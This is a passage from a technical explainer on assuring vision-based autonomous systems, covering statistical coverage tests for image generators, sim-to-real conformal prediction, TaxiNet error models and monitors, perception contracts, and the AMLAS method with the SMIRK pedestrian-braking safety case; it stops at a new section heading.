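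The calculation is valid only if the team fixed the generator, the latent range and *e* before looking at these photographs. If engineers increase *e* until the last photograph is covered, the photographs no longer test the generator. Labelling errors also affect the result, because a photograph with the wrong recorded position is compared with images for the wrong state.

### Runs of many frames

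A controller uses a sequence of images, and one uncovered frame may invalidate a proof about the whole sequence. For example, a safety case might allow a 1% chance that at least one frame is uncovered in a run of 600 frames, which is one minute at ten frames a second.

The probability of at least one uncovered frame is at most the sum of the probabilities for the individual frames (the union bound), here 600*u*. The limit on *u* is then 1% divided by 600, or one in 60,000. Demonstrating this takes about 180,000 independent images with no failures.

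Alternatively, the team can treat each run as the unit and check whether all 600 of its frames are covered. If every run is fully covered, the team needs 299 independent runs, the smallest *n* for which (0.99)<sup>*n*</sup> is no more than 0.05.

The two approaches use almost the same number of photographs, since 299 runs of 600 frames contain 179,400 images, but they require different numbers of independent outings. To get 180,000 independent images, the team would have to go out about 180,000 times, each time under freshly sampled conditions. With runs, 299 outings are enough, because frames within a run can depend on each other in any way.

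*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) describes the same choice for bounds on perception error. A union bound over time steps becomes too loose to be useful as runs get longer, so recent methods calibrate on whole trajectories.

Treating correlated frames as independent can make the evidence look far stronger than it is. For example, a team might collect 3,000 frames from only five runs and find that the generator covers them all. If coverage depends mainly on the light and the state of the tarmac, which barely change during a run, the team has seen only five sets of conditions. The 95% upper limit on the share of conditions that the generator misses is then 45%, not 0.1%. Wong and Kolter's lighting test is also limited because it used 30 test scenes. Even if all 30 had been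 covered, the 95% upper limit on the share of scenes missed would have been 9.5%.

### Photographs from the wrong conditions

These limits also assume that the test photographs come from the same mix of conditions as the images in service. If poorly covered conditions become more common, the uncovered rate can rise in proportion. For example, if the share of wet runways rises from 1% to 20%, as in the earlier example, and all the uncovered images show wet runways, a limit of 0.1% becomes 2%. The test gives no limit for snow if the team took no photographs in snow.

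Recent work on spacecraft shows that a statistical guarantee can fail badly when the data come from a simulator. A servicing spacecraft has to estimate the position and orientation, or pose, of the satellite it is approaching. Almost no labelled photographs from orbit exist, so engineers train and calibrate on synthetic images. The SPEED+ benchmark pairs about 60,000 synthetic images with about 9,500 photographs of a satellite mock-up, taken under either diffuse light or a harsh lamp that simulates sunlight.

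*Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada, 2026) uses conformal prediction, a way of attaching error limits to any trained network. The engineer scores the network's error on labelled calibration images and, for a 90% guarantee, sets the limit at roughly the 90th percentile of the scores. The next score has at least a 90% chance of falling below the limit if it is exchangeable with the calibration scores, meaning that it is equally likely to take any place in their ranking.

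The team calibrated limits on synthetic images so that the sets of poses would contain the true pose 90% of the time. On photographs, the sets contained it 80.4% of the time in diffuse light and 66.0% in harsh light. When the team specified 70%, these figures fell to 10.4% and 1.5%. At the 90% setting, 18.1% of the harshly lit photographs received a plausible set of poses that left out the true one, with no sign of an error.

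Chenni and colleagues then used learned generators to make the synthetic calibration images look like the real photographs while keeping the satellite's pose unchanged. At the 90% setting, the sets calibrated on these images contained the true pose for 92.4% to 93.6% of photographs. This method needed no labelled photographs, but it used unlabelled ones from the same two lighting rigs as the test. At the 95% setting, the sets still fell slightly short, containing the true pose for 93.7% of photographs in harsh light with one of the generators.

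Chenni and colleagues also give a bound that explains the repair. The loss in reliability is at most the total variation distance between the network's error scores on generated images and on real ones, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to any event. The generated images therefore don't have to look real, as long as the network errs on them as it does on real ones. Nobody can measure that distance without labelled real images. Chenni and colleagues also say that their result is empirical and not a guarantee for other targets or lighting.

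The size of the gap also depends on the network. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (Dolgov, 2026) tested a simpler network on the same photographs. Its 90% limits, calibrated on synthetic images, held for only 9–15% of rotation errors in harsh light and 21–38% in diffuse light. In one comparison, more training data and richer image features reduced the rotation error from 1.65 to 1.03 radians on synthetic images, but by only 0.05 radians on the photographs taken in harsh light. A safety team cannot assume that a gap measured with one network will be similar for another, or that progress on generated images will carry over to real ones.

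Conformal prediction could also set *e* for a runway generator. The score would be the distance from a real photograph to the nearest generated image for the same state. With 3,000 calibration photographs and a target of 99.9%, *e* would be the third-largest distance. The spacecraft results show why those photographs must come from the real camera.

Two other 2026 papers look for more general bounds. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) bounds the difference between a simulated system's next state and the real one's, for every state and control input, with a stated probability. The bound depends partly on how smoothly the system changes with its state. Camera images are a harder case because a pixel can change abruptly when the edge of a shadow crosses it.

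*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) bounds the error in new conditions by the training error plus the product of the network's sensitivity and the size of the shift. The size of a shift is harder to estimate from samples with more dimensions, and even the reduced runway images have 128 dimensions. The coverage test avoids this difficulty because it reduces each photograph to a yes or no.

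When conditions do change, the team can collect new data and check whether the old model still applies. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, built a statistical model of perception errors from runs in one environment and proved an upper limit on the probability of an unsafe run. They then used runs from a second environment to calculate the probability that the new environment fell within the model's error ranges. The resulting guarantee combines the probability that the system is safe if the model applies with a stated confidence that it does. A team could recheck a generator's coverage in a similar way, but only after collecting images in the new conditions.

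### Why not test the network directly?

A serious objection to this whole approach is that the coverage test needs independent photographs labelled with the true state, and the team could instead run the perception network on those photographs and count how often its answer violates *P*. They could do this without a generator, a proof or a choice of distance.

The direct test also gives a limit at least as tight as the coverage test's. If the certificate is correct, every violation is an uncovered image, so there can't be more violations than uncovered images. Suppose 12 of 3,000 photographs are uncovered but the network handles all of them correctly. The coverage test puts an upper limit of 0.65% on the violation rate, while the direct test puts it at 0.1%. If the only aim is to bound the failure rate of one network under one mix of conditions, the objection is right and the certificate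 adds nothing.

A safety case should therefore always report the direct test as well. The test also provides a check on the certificate, because if the network violates *P* on a photograph that is supposed to be covered, the proof, the label or the distance calculation must be wrong.

The certificate can still help with three other problems, each under its own conditions.

Coverage depends on the generator and the camera, so it stays valid when engineers retrain or replace the perception network. They need only repeat the proof with the same margin *e*. The direct test is also easy to repeat, because running a new network on stored photographs takes very little computation. If the team had picked 100 candidate networks in advance, a limit that held for all of them at once would be 0.25% instead of 0.1%.

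If engineers train the network on the photographs or adjust it after each result, the photographs no longer give an unbiased direct test. As long as the generator and its latent range stay fixed and the distance measure does not depend on the old network, the coverage result is unaffected because it never involved the network.

**Rare states.** A network might misjudge its position only in a small pocket of states, such as near the runway's edge at one particular angle. If one photograph in 50,000 comes from that pocket, a sample of 3,000 has a 94% chance of missing it. A proof covers the pocket along with every other state. Missing the pocket matters in closed loop, where the controller's own errors can steer the aircraft into it and keep it there.

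But the generator must also cover the pocket, and the 3,000 photographs are just as unlikely to show whether it does. To demonstrate 99.9% coverage separately in each of 16 regions of the state space, with 95% confidence overall, the team would need about 92,000 independent photographs. To do the same for all 16,384 cells in the runway proof, it would need about 208 million in total. A practical argument would have to explain why coverage should be similar in neighbouring states, for example because the generator's misses depend on the weather and not on the aircraft's position.

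If the uncovered rate is below some limit in every state, the violation rate stays below that limit however often each state occurs. The result would therefore still hold for a new controller that spends more time near the runway's edge. An overall coverage figure does not guarantee this, because the misses could all be near the edge. Results from testing the network directly in each region would hold just as well for a different mix of regions, so the certificate helps only if the team can justify uniform coverage more easily than uniform performance by the network. That may be true where the generator's errors come from the light or the weather, which affect all positions alike.

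### Which distance to use

Developers of image generators often report the Fréchet inception distance (FID). An image classifier converts each picture into a list of features, and FID compares the mean *μ* and covariance *Σ* of those features in a real collection (*r*) and a generated one (*g*):

> FID = ‖*μ<sub>r</sub>* − *μ<sub>g</sub>*‖² + Tr(*Σ<sub>r</sub>* + *Σ<sub>g</sub>* − 2(*Σ<sub>r</sub>Σ<sub>g</sub>*)<sup>1/2</sup>).

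A low FID means the two collections are similar overall. It does not give a distance for any single photograph, so it cannot count uncovered images. If one condition in a thousand is missing, the mean and covariance hardly change. FID also ignores the state, so a generator that swaps left and right could score almost perfectly on a symmetrical set of photographs.

Scores for whole collections are more useful for rejecting a generator. *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (2026) compares classifiers' error rates on real and generated images. The largest difference is a lower bound on the total variation distance between the two collections. A large difference shows that the generator is wrong, but a small one may only mean that none of the classifiers detected the fault. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, the differences were too small to separate the generators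 clearly.

Pixel distance gives a figure for each photograph, and verification tools can work with it. But equal distances can have very different effects, as with the runway images. In the simulated cart-pole task, where a cart balances a pole, Geng and colleagues trained two generators with the same mean squared pixel error of 0.0019. The controller's action was off by an average of 0.038 with one and 0.014 with the other.

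Akinwande and colleagues found a similar problem in their braking task. On greyscale images, their generator's pixel error was only 10% lower than the earlier GAN's (0.167 against 0.186). Its structural similarity, a score that compares local patterns and equals 1 for identical images, was much higher (0.713 against 0.449). The GAN had matched the scene's average brightness but lost its structure. A pixel limit loose enough to allow nearly all real images may therefore also allow changes that hide the vehicle ahead, in which case the margin cannot be proved.

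The team can instead measure distance in the perception network's features, the numbers it computes partway between image and answer. This is sound because if a real image's features lie within *e* of a generated image's features, and the rest of the network gives an acceptable answer everywhere within that distance, then the answer on the real image is acceptable. Differences between images that don't change the features no longer count against coverage, so the margin can be easier to prove.

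However, retraining changes the features, so the team must repeat the coverage test for each new network, on photographs it has not seen. Measuring later in the network brings the test closer to direct testing. At the output, the test compares the network's answers on real and generated images, and anyone who has the answer on a real image can check it against the true state.

| Measure | A figure for each photograph? | Can it support the proof? | After retraining |
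|---|---|---|---|
| FID | No | No | Unchanged, but gives no bound |
| Pixel distance | Yes | Yes, if the margin is large enough | Coverage result still holds |
| Network's features | Yes | Yes | Coverage test must be repeated |
| Network's output | Yes | Yes, but amounts to direct testing | Coverage test must be repeated |

A team that wants to use one coverage result for several networks therefore needs a distance that does not depend on any of them. Of the measures in the table, only pixel distance meets that need and supports a proof, so the team must find a generator accurate enough to work with a small *e*.

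## The same taxiing task assured without generated images

Testing a perception network directly on labelled photographs shows how often it errs, but not whether its errors would take an aircraft off the taxiway, because a single error may do no harm while two in a row in the same direction can be enough. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) works out the consequences by replacing both the camera and the network with a statistical model of the network's errors, so it needs no image generator.

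They studied TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along the centreline of a taxiway. Like the network that Katz and colleagues verified, it estimates distance from the centreline and heading. But it has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, and verification tools can handle only networks of modest size. The size of an error model depends on how many different outputs the network can give, so the network can be any size.

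### From a confusion matrix to a failure probability

The team first divided the possible states into five bands of distance from the centreline, each 3.2 metres wide, and three headings: left, straight and right. The aircraft fails if it goes more than 8 metres from the centreline or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

They then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images and counted its answers in a confusion matrix, with a row for each true class and a column for each estimated class. These are the counts for heading.

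| True heading | Read as left | Read as straight | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 | 91 | 0 |
| Straight | 2,139 | 4,748 | 148 |
| Right | 211 | 744 | 1,017 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives a probability. For example, TaxiNet recognised a straight heading in 4,748 of 7,035 images, or 67.5%. A second matrix gives these probabilities for distance. Overall, TaxiNet classified 70% of headings and 62% of distances correctly.

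The next step combines these probabilities with the steering rule and a simple model of the aircraft's motion. Write *α*(*s*, *y*) for the probability that the network outputs estimate *y* in state *s*. Then

> probability of moving from *s* to *s′* = the sum of *α*(*s*, *y*) over every estimate *y* whose steering command takes the aircraft from *s* to *s′*.

The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. If the aircraft is centred and pointing straight ahead, the published probabilities give a 61% chance that the controller keeps it straight, 27% that it turns right and 12% that it turns left. After a right turn, the aircraft is right of the centreline and pointing right, with a 3.7% chance of turning right again and passing the 35-degree limit. The chance of failing this way within two steps is therefore 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1%.

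PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, does this calculation for every possible path. It analysed one version of the system over 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second.

### Confidence intervals and a run-time guard

The probabilities in the chain are estimates from a finite set of images, so Păsăreanu and colleagues used a second tool, FACT, which treats each probability as unknown. FACT derives a formula for the failure probability in terms of the unknowns, uses the image counts to find a confidence interval for each unknown, and searches those intervals for the lowest and highest failure probability. This is much slower than the PRISM calculation, and the team could not get beyond a horizon of four steps within two hours.

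To get even that far, the team left out every misreading that never occurred in the data. One of these is reading a left heading as right, the zero in the top row of the table. It occurred in none of the 2,101 images, but its true rate could still be as high as 0.14% at 95% confidence. It is also among the most dangerous errors, because the controller may turn an aircraft that already points left further left, past the limit. The team compared the intervals with and without the unseen misreadings for one property over three steps and found very little difference. A safety case for a longer run would need to repeat that comparison.

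They also tested a run-time guard that rejects images TaxiNet is likely to get wrong. To build it, they looked for patterns of activity inside TaxiNet that accompanied errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees in a separate set of 5,554 images. The guard rejected 1,983 of the 11,108 images. On the rest, TaxiNet's heading accuracy rose from 70% to 76%, and the two-step calculation above gives a failure probability of about 0.4% instead of 1%.

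When the guard rejects an image, the system takes another, and it stops after ten rejections in a row. If each image has an independent 17.9% chance of rejection, ten in a row happen about three times in 100 million. But a single cause, such as low sun, can spoil all ten images, so the system may stop far more often than that.

### What a single error model hides

The chain treats perception errors as independent in the same way. It assumes that the labelled images are a representative sample of a fixed set of conditions, and it draws a new error from that sample at every step. In effect, the light can change from noon to dusk and back within a few seconds.

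Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, split the TaxiNet images into bright and dark sets and found that the network's accuracy for heading was 91% in bright images but only 54% in dark ones. In the dark set, it classified more of the centred, straight-ahead images as pointing left (621) than it classified correctly (499).

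They then built a separate chain for each kind of light and analysed two consecutive periods of 20 steps. The table shows the highest failure probability for any aircraft that has at least a 90% chance of starting centred and straight.

| First period, then second | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled images throughout | 30.7% |

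The pooled figure is ten times the true figure for a bright day and just over half the true figure for a dark one. An assessor who saw only the pooled figure would not learn that restricting the operational design domain to bright light removes most of the risk.

Watson and colleagues also bounded the failure probability when the light changes in an unknown order. If the failure probability in any one period is at most *ε* for every permitted starting distribution, and the aircraft that survive the period again have a permitted distribution, then the failure probability over *k* periods is at most 1 − (1 − *ε*)<sup>*k*</sup>. They proved that these conditions hold with *ε* = 0.306 for any mixture of bright and dark periods, so the failure probability is at most 52% over two periods and 84% over five. The comparison between bright and dark is more informative than the absolute figures, which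 they caution against taking literally because the model of the aircraft is so coarse.

### The weakest assumption that keeps the aircraft safe

Another approach is to work out, before measuring any perception errors, which ones the aircraft can tolerate. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues modelled only the controller and the aircraft's motion, and allowed the perception estimates to take any value. They then derived the weakest assumption on perception, which a perception system satisfies if and only if the modelled aircraft is safe with that system.

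The algorithm starts from the failed states and works backwards. It marks each state from which the aircraft fails regardless of the next estimate, then forbids every estimate that leads to a marked state. It also forbids any sequence of estimates that could lead to several states if at least one of them has failed. The result is a small state machine that lists the permitted estimates at each point.

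Suppose there are three distance bands and three headings, and the aircraft is right of the centreline and pointing right, so it must turn left. Of the nine possible estimates, three produce a left turn: "right of centre, pointing right", "right of centre, straight" and "centred, pointing right". The last two are wrong but harmless. Engineers can use labelled images to test a network against the looser requirement that its estimate produce the correct turn, and the team's industrial partner has used such requirements to help specify the network.

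In service, nobody can check an estimate against the true state, because the aircraft relies on the network to find that state. The team therefore derived a stricter assumption that refers only to the sequence of estimates. A run-time monitor can enforce it by stopping the aircraft when the network outputs a forbidden estimate. The monitor has 7 states with three distance bands and 301 with 101 bands. The tool took 82 seconds to derive the larger monitor.

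This monitor works without the true state because the model fixes the aircraft's starting position and gives exactly one result for each steering command. The seven states match the seven combinations of distance and heading that the modelled aircraft can reach. The monitor is thus a form of dead reckoning that works out where the aircraft should be from the commands so far. If a gust or a slipping tyre puts the real aircraft somewhere else, the monitor can permit a dangerous estimate. The safety case therefore replaces assumptions about images with substantial assumptions about how the tyres and wind affect the aircraft's motion.

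The team also found that, with TaxiNet's measured error rates, the probability of the monitor stopping the aircraft approached 1 as the run got longer, though more slowly for a more accurate version of the network. Stopping may be acceptable on a taxiway, but an aircraft about to land can't stop.

### Perception contracts

In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) combined the two ideas, using both the safety requirement and a particular network's errors. They start with a controller that engineers have proved safe under perfect perception. The proof uses an invariant, a condition that stays true at every step, such as "the car is within its lane". A perception contract is a set of pairs, each with a true state and an estimate of it, where acting on the estimate preserves the invariant. The contract can allow large errors in the middle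 of the lane and only small ones near the edge.

To find a contract, a learning algorithm proposes a rule that includes all the pairs observed on a set of labelled images. A verification tool then looks for a pair that satisfies the rule but breaks the invariant. If it finds one, the algorithm revises the rule and the tool checks it again. The team did this for a lane-following electric vehicle and for a farm robot that drives between rows of crops.

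Engineers can then prove that the system is safe if the network satisfies the contract, but they can only test whether the network satisfies it. A proof that uses a generator has the same division, between margin and coverage, but here a list of states and estimates that an assessor can read replaces the untestable set of all images.

*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) calculates how many test images are needed, using the same kind of bound as the driving study did for sampled starting states. A team needs about 15,000 images to show with 95% confidence that the true share of images satisfying the contract is at most one percentage point below the share in the sample. However, the paper's algorithm fits the contract to the same images that it counts, so an assessor should ask for a fresh set. The proof of safety also requires the network to satisfy the contract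 on every image, so a share of 99% is not enough.

Contracts can also help set the operational design domain. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm for a vision-based landing system that starts with a wide range of conditions and fits a contract to them. If it cannot prove that the aircraft converges on its approach path, it narrows the range and tries again. The team found conditions under which the proof succeeds, both in a simulator with adjustable sunlight and in Google Earth views of Heathrow and O'Hare with adjustable light and snow. Those ranges are software settings, so someone still has to show what conditions they correspond to at a real airport.

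Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, used contracts while the system was running. Given an estimate, their method finds all the states that could have produced it and steers as if the vehicle were in the most dangerous one. In 45 simulated driving scenarios where the original system had failed, the method prevented 33 of the failures. When the vehicle stayed safe, it needed only 2.8% more time on average. They attribute the other 12 failures to states missing from the set the method had learned from data, and engineers can only test whether that set includes the states it should.

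### Computing every view of a reconstructed scene

An explicit rendering method keeps the images but replaces the learned generator with a formula. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of coloured, partly transparent blobs fitted to photographs. To draw a view, software projects the blobs onto the image and blends their colours in order of depth. With bounds derived for each of these operations, the method computes lower and upper bounds on each pixel's colour over a range of camera positions and angles. Every image from that range is guaranteed to lie within these bounds.

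State faithfulness is easier to argue here because the camera's position is an input to the geometry rather than something a network has learned to depict. There are also no latent variables with unknown meanings. But the scene includes the light and shadows of the day it was photographed. The program can vary the blobs' colours, positions and opacity, and an engineer would have to decide which variations represent rain or dusk.

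The bounds are also loose. The team measured the average gap between the lowest and highest colour, on a scale where black and white are 1.73 apart. For a simulated airport made of 878,217 blobs, the bounds over a small range of camera positions had a gap of 0.64, compared with 0.07 among randomly sampled views. Computing the bounds took 20 minutes at 160 by 160 pixels. For a real garden, the gaps were 1.10 and 0.08. Sampling can miss extreme views, so the true gaps may be somewhat larger than the sampled ones, but bounds this wide also include many images that no camera would take, which would make a taxiing proof much harder. Dividing the camera range into smaller pieces tightens the bounds but takes more computing time.

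### What each approach asks an assessor to believe

| Approach | What the assessor must believe | What would count against it | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned generator | Every real image is close to a generated one for the same state | A photograph with no close match | Any easy way to inspect the assumption |
| Error model | Error rates in service match the measured ones, and errors are independent from step to step | Different rates in new data, or errors that persist | Guarantees for individual runs, and reuse with other networks |
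| Weakest assumption with monitor | The aircraft starts and moves as modelled | A logged run that departs from the model | Availability, since the aircraft may stop often |
| Perception contract | The network's estimates always satisfy the contract | One labelled image that breaks it | Reuse of test results with other networks |
| Explicit rendering | The reconstructed scene matches the real place in all permitted conditions | A photograph with colours outside the bounds | Tight bounds, and conditions absent from the scene |

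A single photograph can refute a contract or a coverage claim, but not an error model, which already allows for mistakes. Refuting an error model takes enough data to show that one of its rates is wrong. The data must also include whole sequences, because a shuffled set of images can't show whether errors persist from one image to the next.

None of these methods removes the problem of simulated data. Păsăreanu and colleagues give the taxiing system as an example of a system whose developers train and test the network on simulated images. An error model built from such images describes how the network errs in the simulator, and the spacecraft results showed how different a network's errors on real photographs can be.

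For one finished network in well-sampled conditions, an error model is easier to defend than an image generator. Developers already compute confusion matrices, and an assessor can check one by counting. But developers have to measure the errors again whenever they retrain the network, whereas one coverage result based on pixel distance can apply to a series of networks. Validating a generator is much harder, though, because it has to match every kind of image the camera may take, including differences that would never affect the network's answer.

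A team can also use a generator without relying on it for a proof. Astorga and colleagues suggest using one to search for images on which a network violates its contract. If the generator's coverage has a gap, the search may miss a fault, but the proof that the system is safe whenever the network satisfies its contract still holds.

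## AMLAS and the SMIRK pedestrian-braking safety case

A generator that only helps engineers search for faults needs less supporting evidence than one whose images define what a proof covers. An assessor therefore has to know where the generator enters the safety case to judge how much evidence is enough. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, sets out the structure of such a case for a single machine-learned component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) published the method in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) published a revised version, with a worked example about stop signs, in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*.

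### Six stages, each with its own argument

In each stage, the team produces documents, data or test results, known as artefacts. It then uses them to fill in an argument pattern, a GSN diagram with blanks for the system's details. The 2021 guidance has 34 artefacts, lettered from A (the system's safety requirements) to HH (the finished deployment argument).

| Stage | Main artefacts | Top claim of the argument |
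|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component | The component meets these requirements in the defined environment |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable requirements for the model's performance and robustness | The model meets the component's safety requirements |
| 3. Data management | Data requirements, three data sets and a log of how the team made them | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model |
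| 4. Model learning | The model, a development log and internal test results | The development of the model is sufficient |
| 5. Verification | Independent test results, formal proofs or both | The model meets each measurable requirement |
| 6. Deployment | Integration test results and a plan for handling errors in service | The component still meets its safety requirements inside the full system |

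In the stop-sign example, stage 1 requires a car's object detector to find a stop sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it. In stage 2, the team turns this and two related requirements into a single target, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines how many signs the detector finds, how many it reports that aren't there and how well its boxes fit. The detector must also reach that score across three or four levels each of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage, which gives 1,728 combinations.

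AMLAS covers only the learned component. Its top claim assumes that the engineers responsible for the whole system gave the component the right safety requirements, and the system's safety case has to support that assumption.

### Four requirements on data

Stage 3 matters most for a generator because it governs where images come from. The team must write four kinds of data requirements. Relevance means the data match the intended operating conditions, for example that every image shows the scene from the height of the car's camera. Completeness means the data include all the conditions that could affect the model. Accuracy concerns the labels, such as how tightly a box must fit around a pedestrian. Balance concerns the number of samples of each kind.

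The data argument then has to show that these requirements are good enough and that the data meet them. It covers the development data, the internal test data that developers use to choose between models, and the verification data, which a separate team keeps hidden from the developers. The verification data should contain a disproportionate number of difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

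In the stop-sign example, the team finds too few images of heavy rain and adds synthetic ones. This makes the data more complete, but someone must also show that the synthetic images are relevant, meaning that synthetic rain affects the detector in the same way as real rain. The example includes no evidence of this.

### Simulators and formal models

Hawkins and colleagues use "shall" for requirements and put advice in notes, including their most direct remarks on simulated data. They advise teams to record the simulator's configuration and suggest that the simulator might need a separate approval process. They also say a team should identify the gaps between simulation and reality and show that these gaps do not matter for safety. The mandatory text is more general and requires the team to consider the gap between its samples and the real environment when validating relevance.

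AMLAS requires a team using formal verification to demonstrate that its formal model is valid. The argument pattern includes a claim that the formal model sufficiently represents both the learned model and its operating environment. In the runway proof by Katz and colleagues, the tools analysed the perception network itself, so the part about the learned model is easy to support. The part about the operating environment requires showing that the generator is adequate. Hawkins and colleagues leave the overall claim undeveloped, so a team can include an argument about the generator there but has no AMLAS template to follow.

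The stop-sign example shows how easily a team could overlook this claim. Paterson and colleagues propose to verify the detector in fog with DeepCert, a tool that combines a mathematical model of fog with the neural network. For each verification image, the tool can show that no amount of fog below some level *ε* changes the network's prediction. In their illustration, the detector meets its requirement up to *ε* = 0.5, and they suggest this may be enough if the fog is never thicker than that in normal operation.

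This certificate is conditional on the fog model rather than on a learned generator. It needs evidence that *ε* = 0.5 corresponds to some measurable visibility and that real fog changes an image as the model does. For example, if the model whitens every pixel equally, it will not reproduce the way real fog hides distant signs more than near ones.

The 2021 guidance requires a team that uses a simulator for integration testing to show that the simulator represents the actual operating environment, and its argument pattern includes a claim to that effect. Hawkins and colleagues prefer tests on the real system where possible, because simulators reproduce friction and sensor noise poorly. The 2025 deployment pattern covers hardware changes, integration tests and in-service monitoring, but has no separate claim about simulation. A team that tests in simulation should therefore keep the claim from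 the 2021 version.

### SMIRK and its simulated road

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in ESI Pro-SiVIC, a commercial driving simulator. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published a complete AMLAS safety case for its pedestrian-recognition component, along with the system's code and 185 gigabytes of data. They believe this was the first full application of AMLAS by people other than its developers.

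A simulated radar detects an object ahead and estimates the time to collision. If the estimate is under four seconds, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to YOLOv5, an object-detection network. If the network finds a pedestrian, an out-of-distribution monitor checks whether the figure resembles the training data. The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then redraws it. It redraws familiar images well, so a large error suggests the image is unfamiliar. If the figure passes this check and a few common-sense rules, such as that pedestrians can't be in midair, the car brakes at full power.

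The monitor can veto braking but cannot start it. It therefore protects against "ghost braking", in which the car brakes hard for something that isn't a pedestrian, but not against missed pedestrians. Borg and colleagues identified both hazards and judged ghost braking much harder for the driver to counteract.

SMIRK's operational design domain (ODD) is deliberately small. SMIRK operates on single-lane country roads in clear daylight with the sun overhead, at up to 70 km/h and with no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who must be upright and either standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

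The team built the data sets from eight human figures in the simulator's catalogue, running 616 scripted scenarios with each and varying speed, direction and distance. They also ran 100 scenarios with simple shapes, such as cones and cubes, to represent objects that should not trigger braking. They then divided the figures between the data sets, training the detector on two men and a woman and putting a different woman, a child and a male construction worker in the verification data.

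This split is stricter than dividing the images at random, which would have put nearly identical frames in both sets. Still, the 202,712 verification images with a pedestrian show only three different pedestrian figures. If those three were a random sample of how pedestrians look, and the detector recognised all of them, it could still fail to recognise up to 63% of appearances, at 95% confidence.

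### What the tests found

The table gives the results on the verification data. Each percentage is a share of all images within the stated distance, except in the last row, where it is a share of five-frame windows.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
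| False detections within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Windows with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements. The detector alone produced too many false detections, and the monitor brought them within the limit. But an assessor should question the last row. Under the written requirement, the system may miss a pedestrian in more than one frame in at most 1% of five-frame sequences. The results use a 3% limit instead. With the monitor, SMIRK meets that limit but not the required 1%.

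The monitor cut false detections by a factor of 14, but it also made misses within 50 metres about 18 times as common. Most of the extra misses involved the construction worker, probably because his clothes looked unlike those of the three training figures. Over all distances, the number of misses rose from 54 to 2,600 for him, from 74 to 87 for the woman, and from 4,126 to 4,329 for the child. Once the monitor rejects an object, SMIRK continues to treat it as an anomaly, so one bad frame can prevent braking for the rest of the encounter. The team's log of known errors covers distant children and partly hidden pedestrians but not the construction worker, although construction workers are especially likely to be standing in a road.

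The team also tested the complete system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course, four of them with the construction worker. SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity every time and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit them at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second. SMIRK did not brake in any of the 13 scenarios with simple shapes. Repeating the 38 scenarios with small random changes was also successful.

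Tests with the simple shapes are weak evidence that the system would avoid ghost braking on a real road. Borg and colleagues point out that their scenes contain only scripted objects, so the detector never had to tell a pedestrian from a signpost, a deer or a bush. The monitor may also miss bad weather, because the final version examines only the area around the detected figure. An early version that examined the whole image showed promise at detecting nightfall and heavy fog, but it could not reject the simple shapes.

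### How far the safety case reaches

The safety case is about the simulator, although its ODD reads like a description of a Swedish country road. Borg and colleagues used the simulator's catalogue to determine which pedestrians could appear. They checked the relevance of the data by reviewing the scripts and inspecting a sample of images, and relied on the simulator for accurate labels. For the system tests, they considered only scenarios they could script.

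These choices fit the team's purpose. SMIRK's operating environment is Pro-SiVIC, so tests in Pro-SiVIC represent it exactly, and the team doesn't need to claim in the deployment argument that the simulator resembles a real road. The team says nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. They expect its requirements to carry over to a real system, but expect the data management and deployment stages to change the most.

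The results might not even carry over to another simulator. In earlier work, members of the team ran very similar test scenarios in two simulators and got considerably different results. The SMIRK team also gave every simulated pedestrian the same radar signature, and acknowledges that more realistic signatures might have changed the system test results.

SMIRK is a good example of how to organise the evidence, and because it is open, outsiders can find problems such as the one involving the construction worker. But a completed AMLAS argument can be entirely about simulated images, and an assessor has to read the environment description to find that out.

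### AMLAS-RL and training in a simulator

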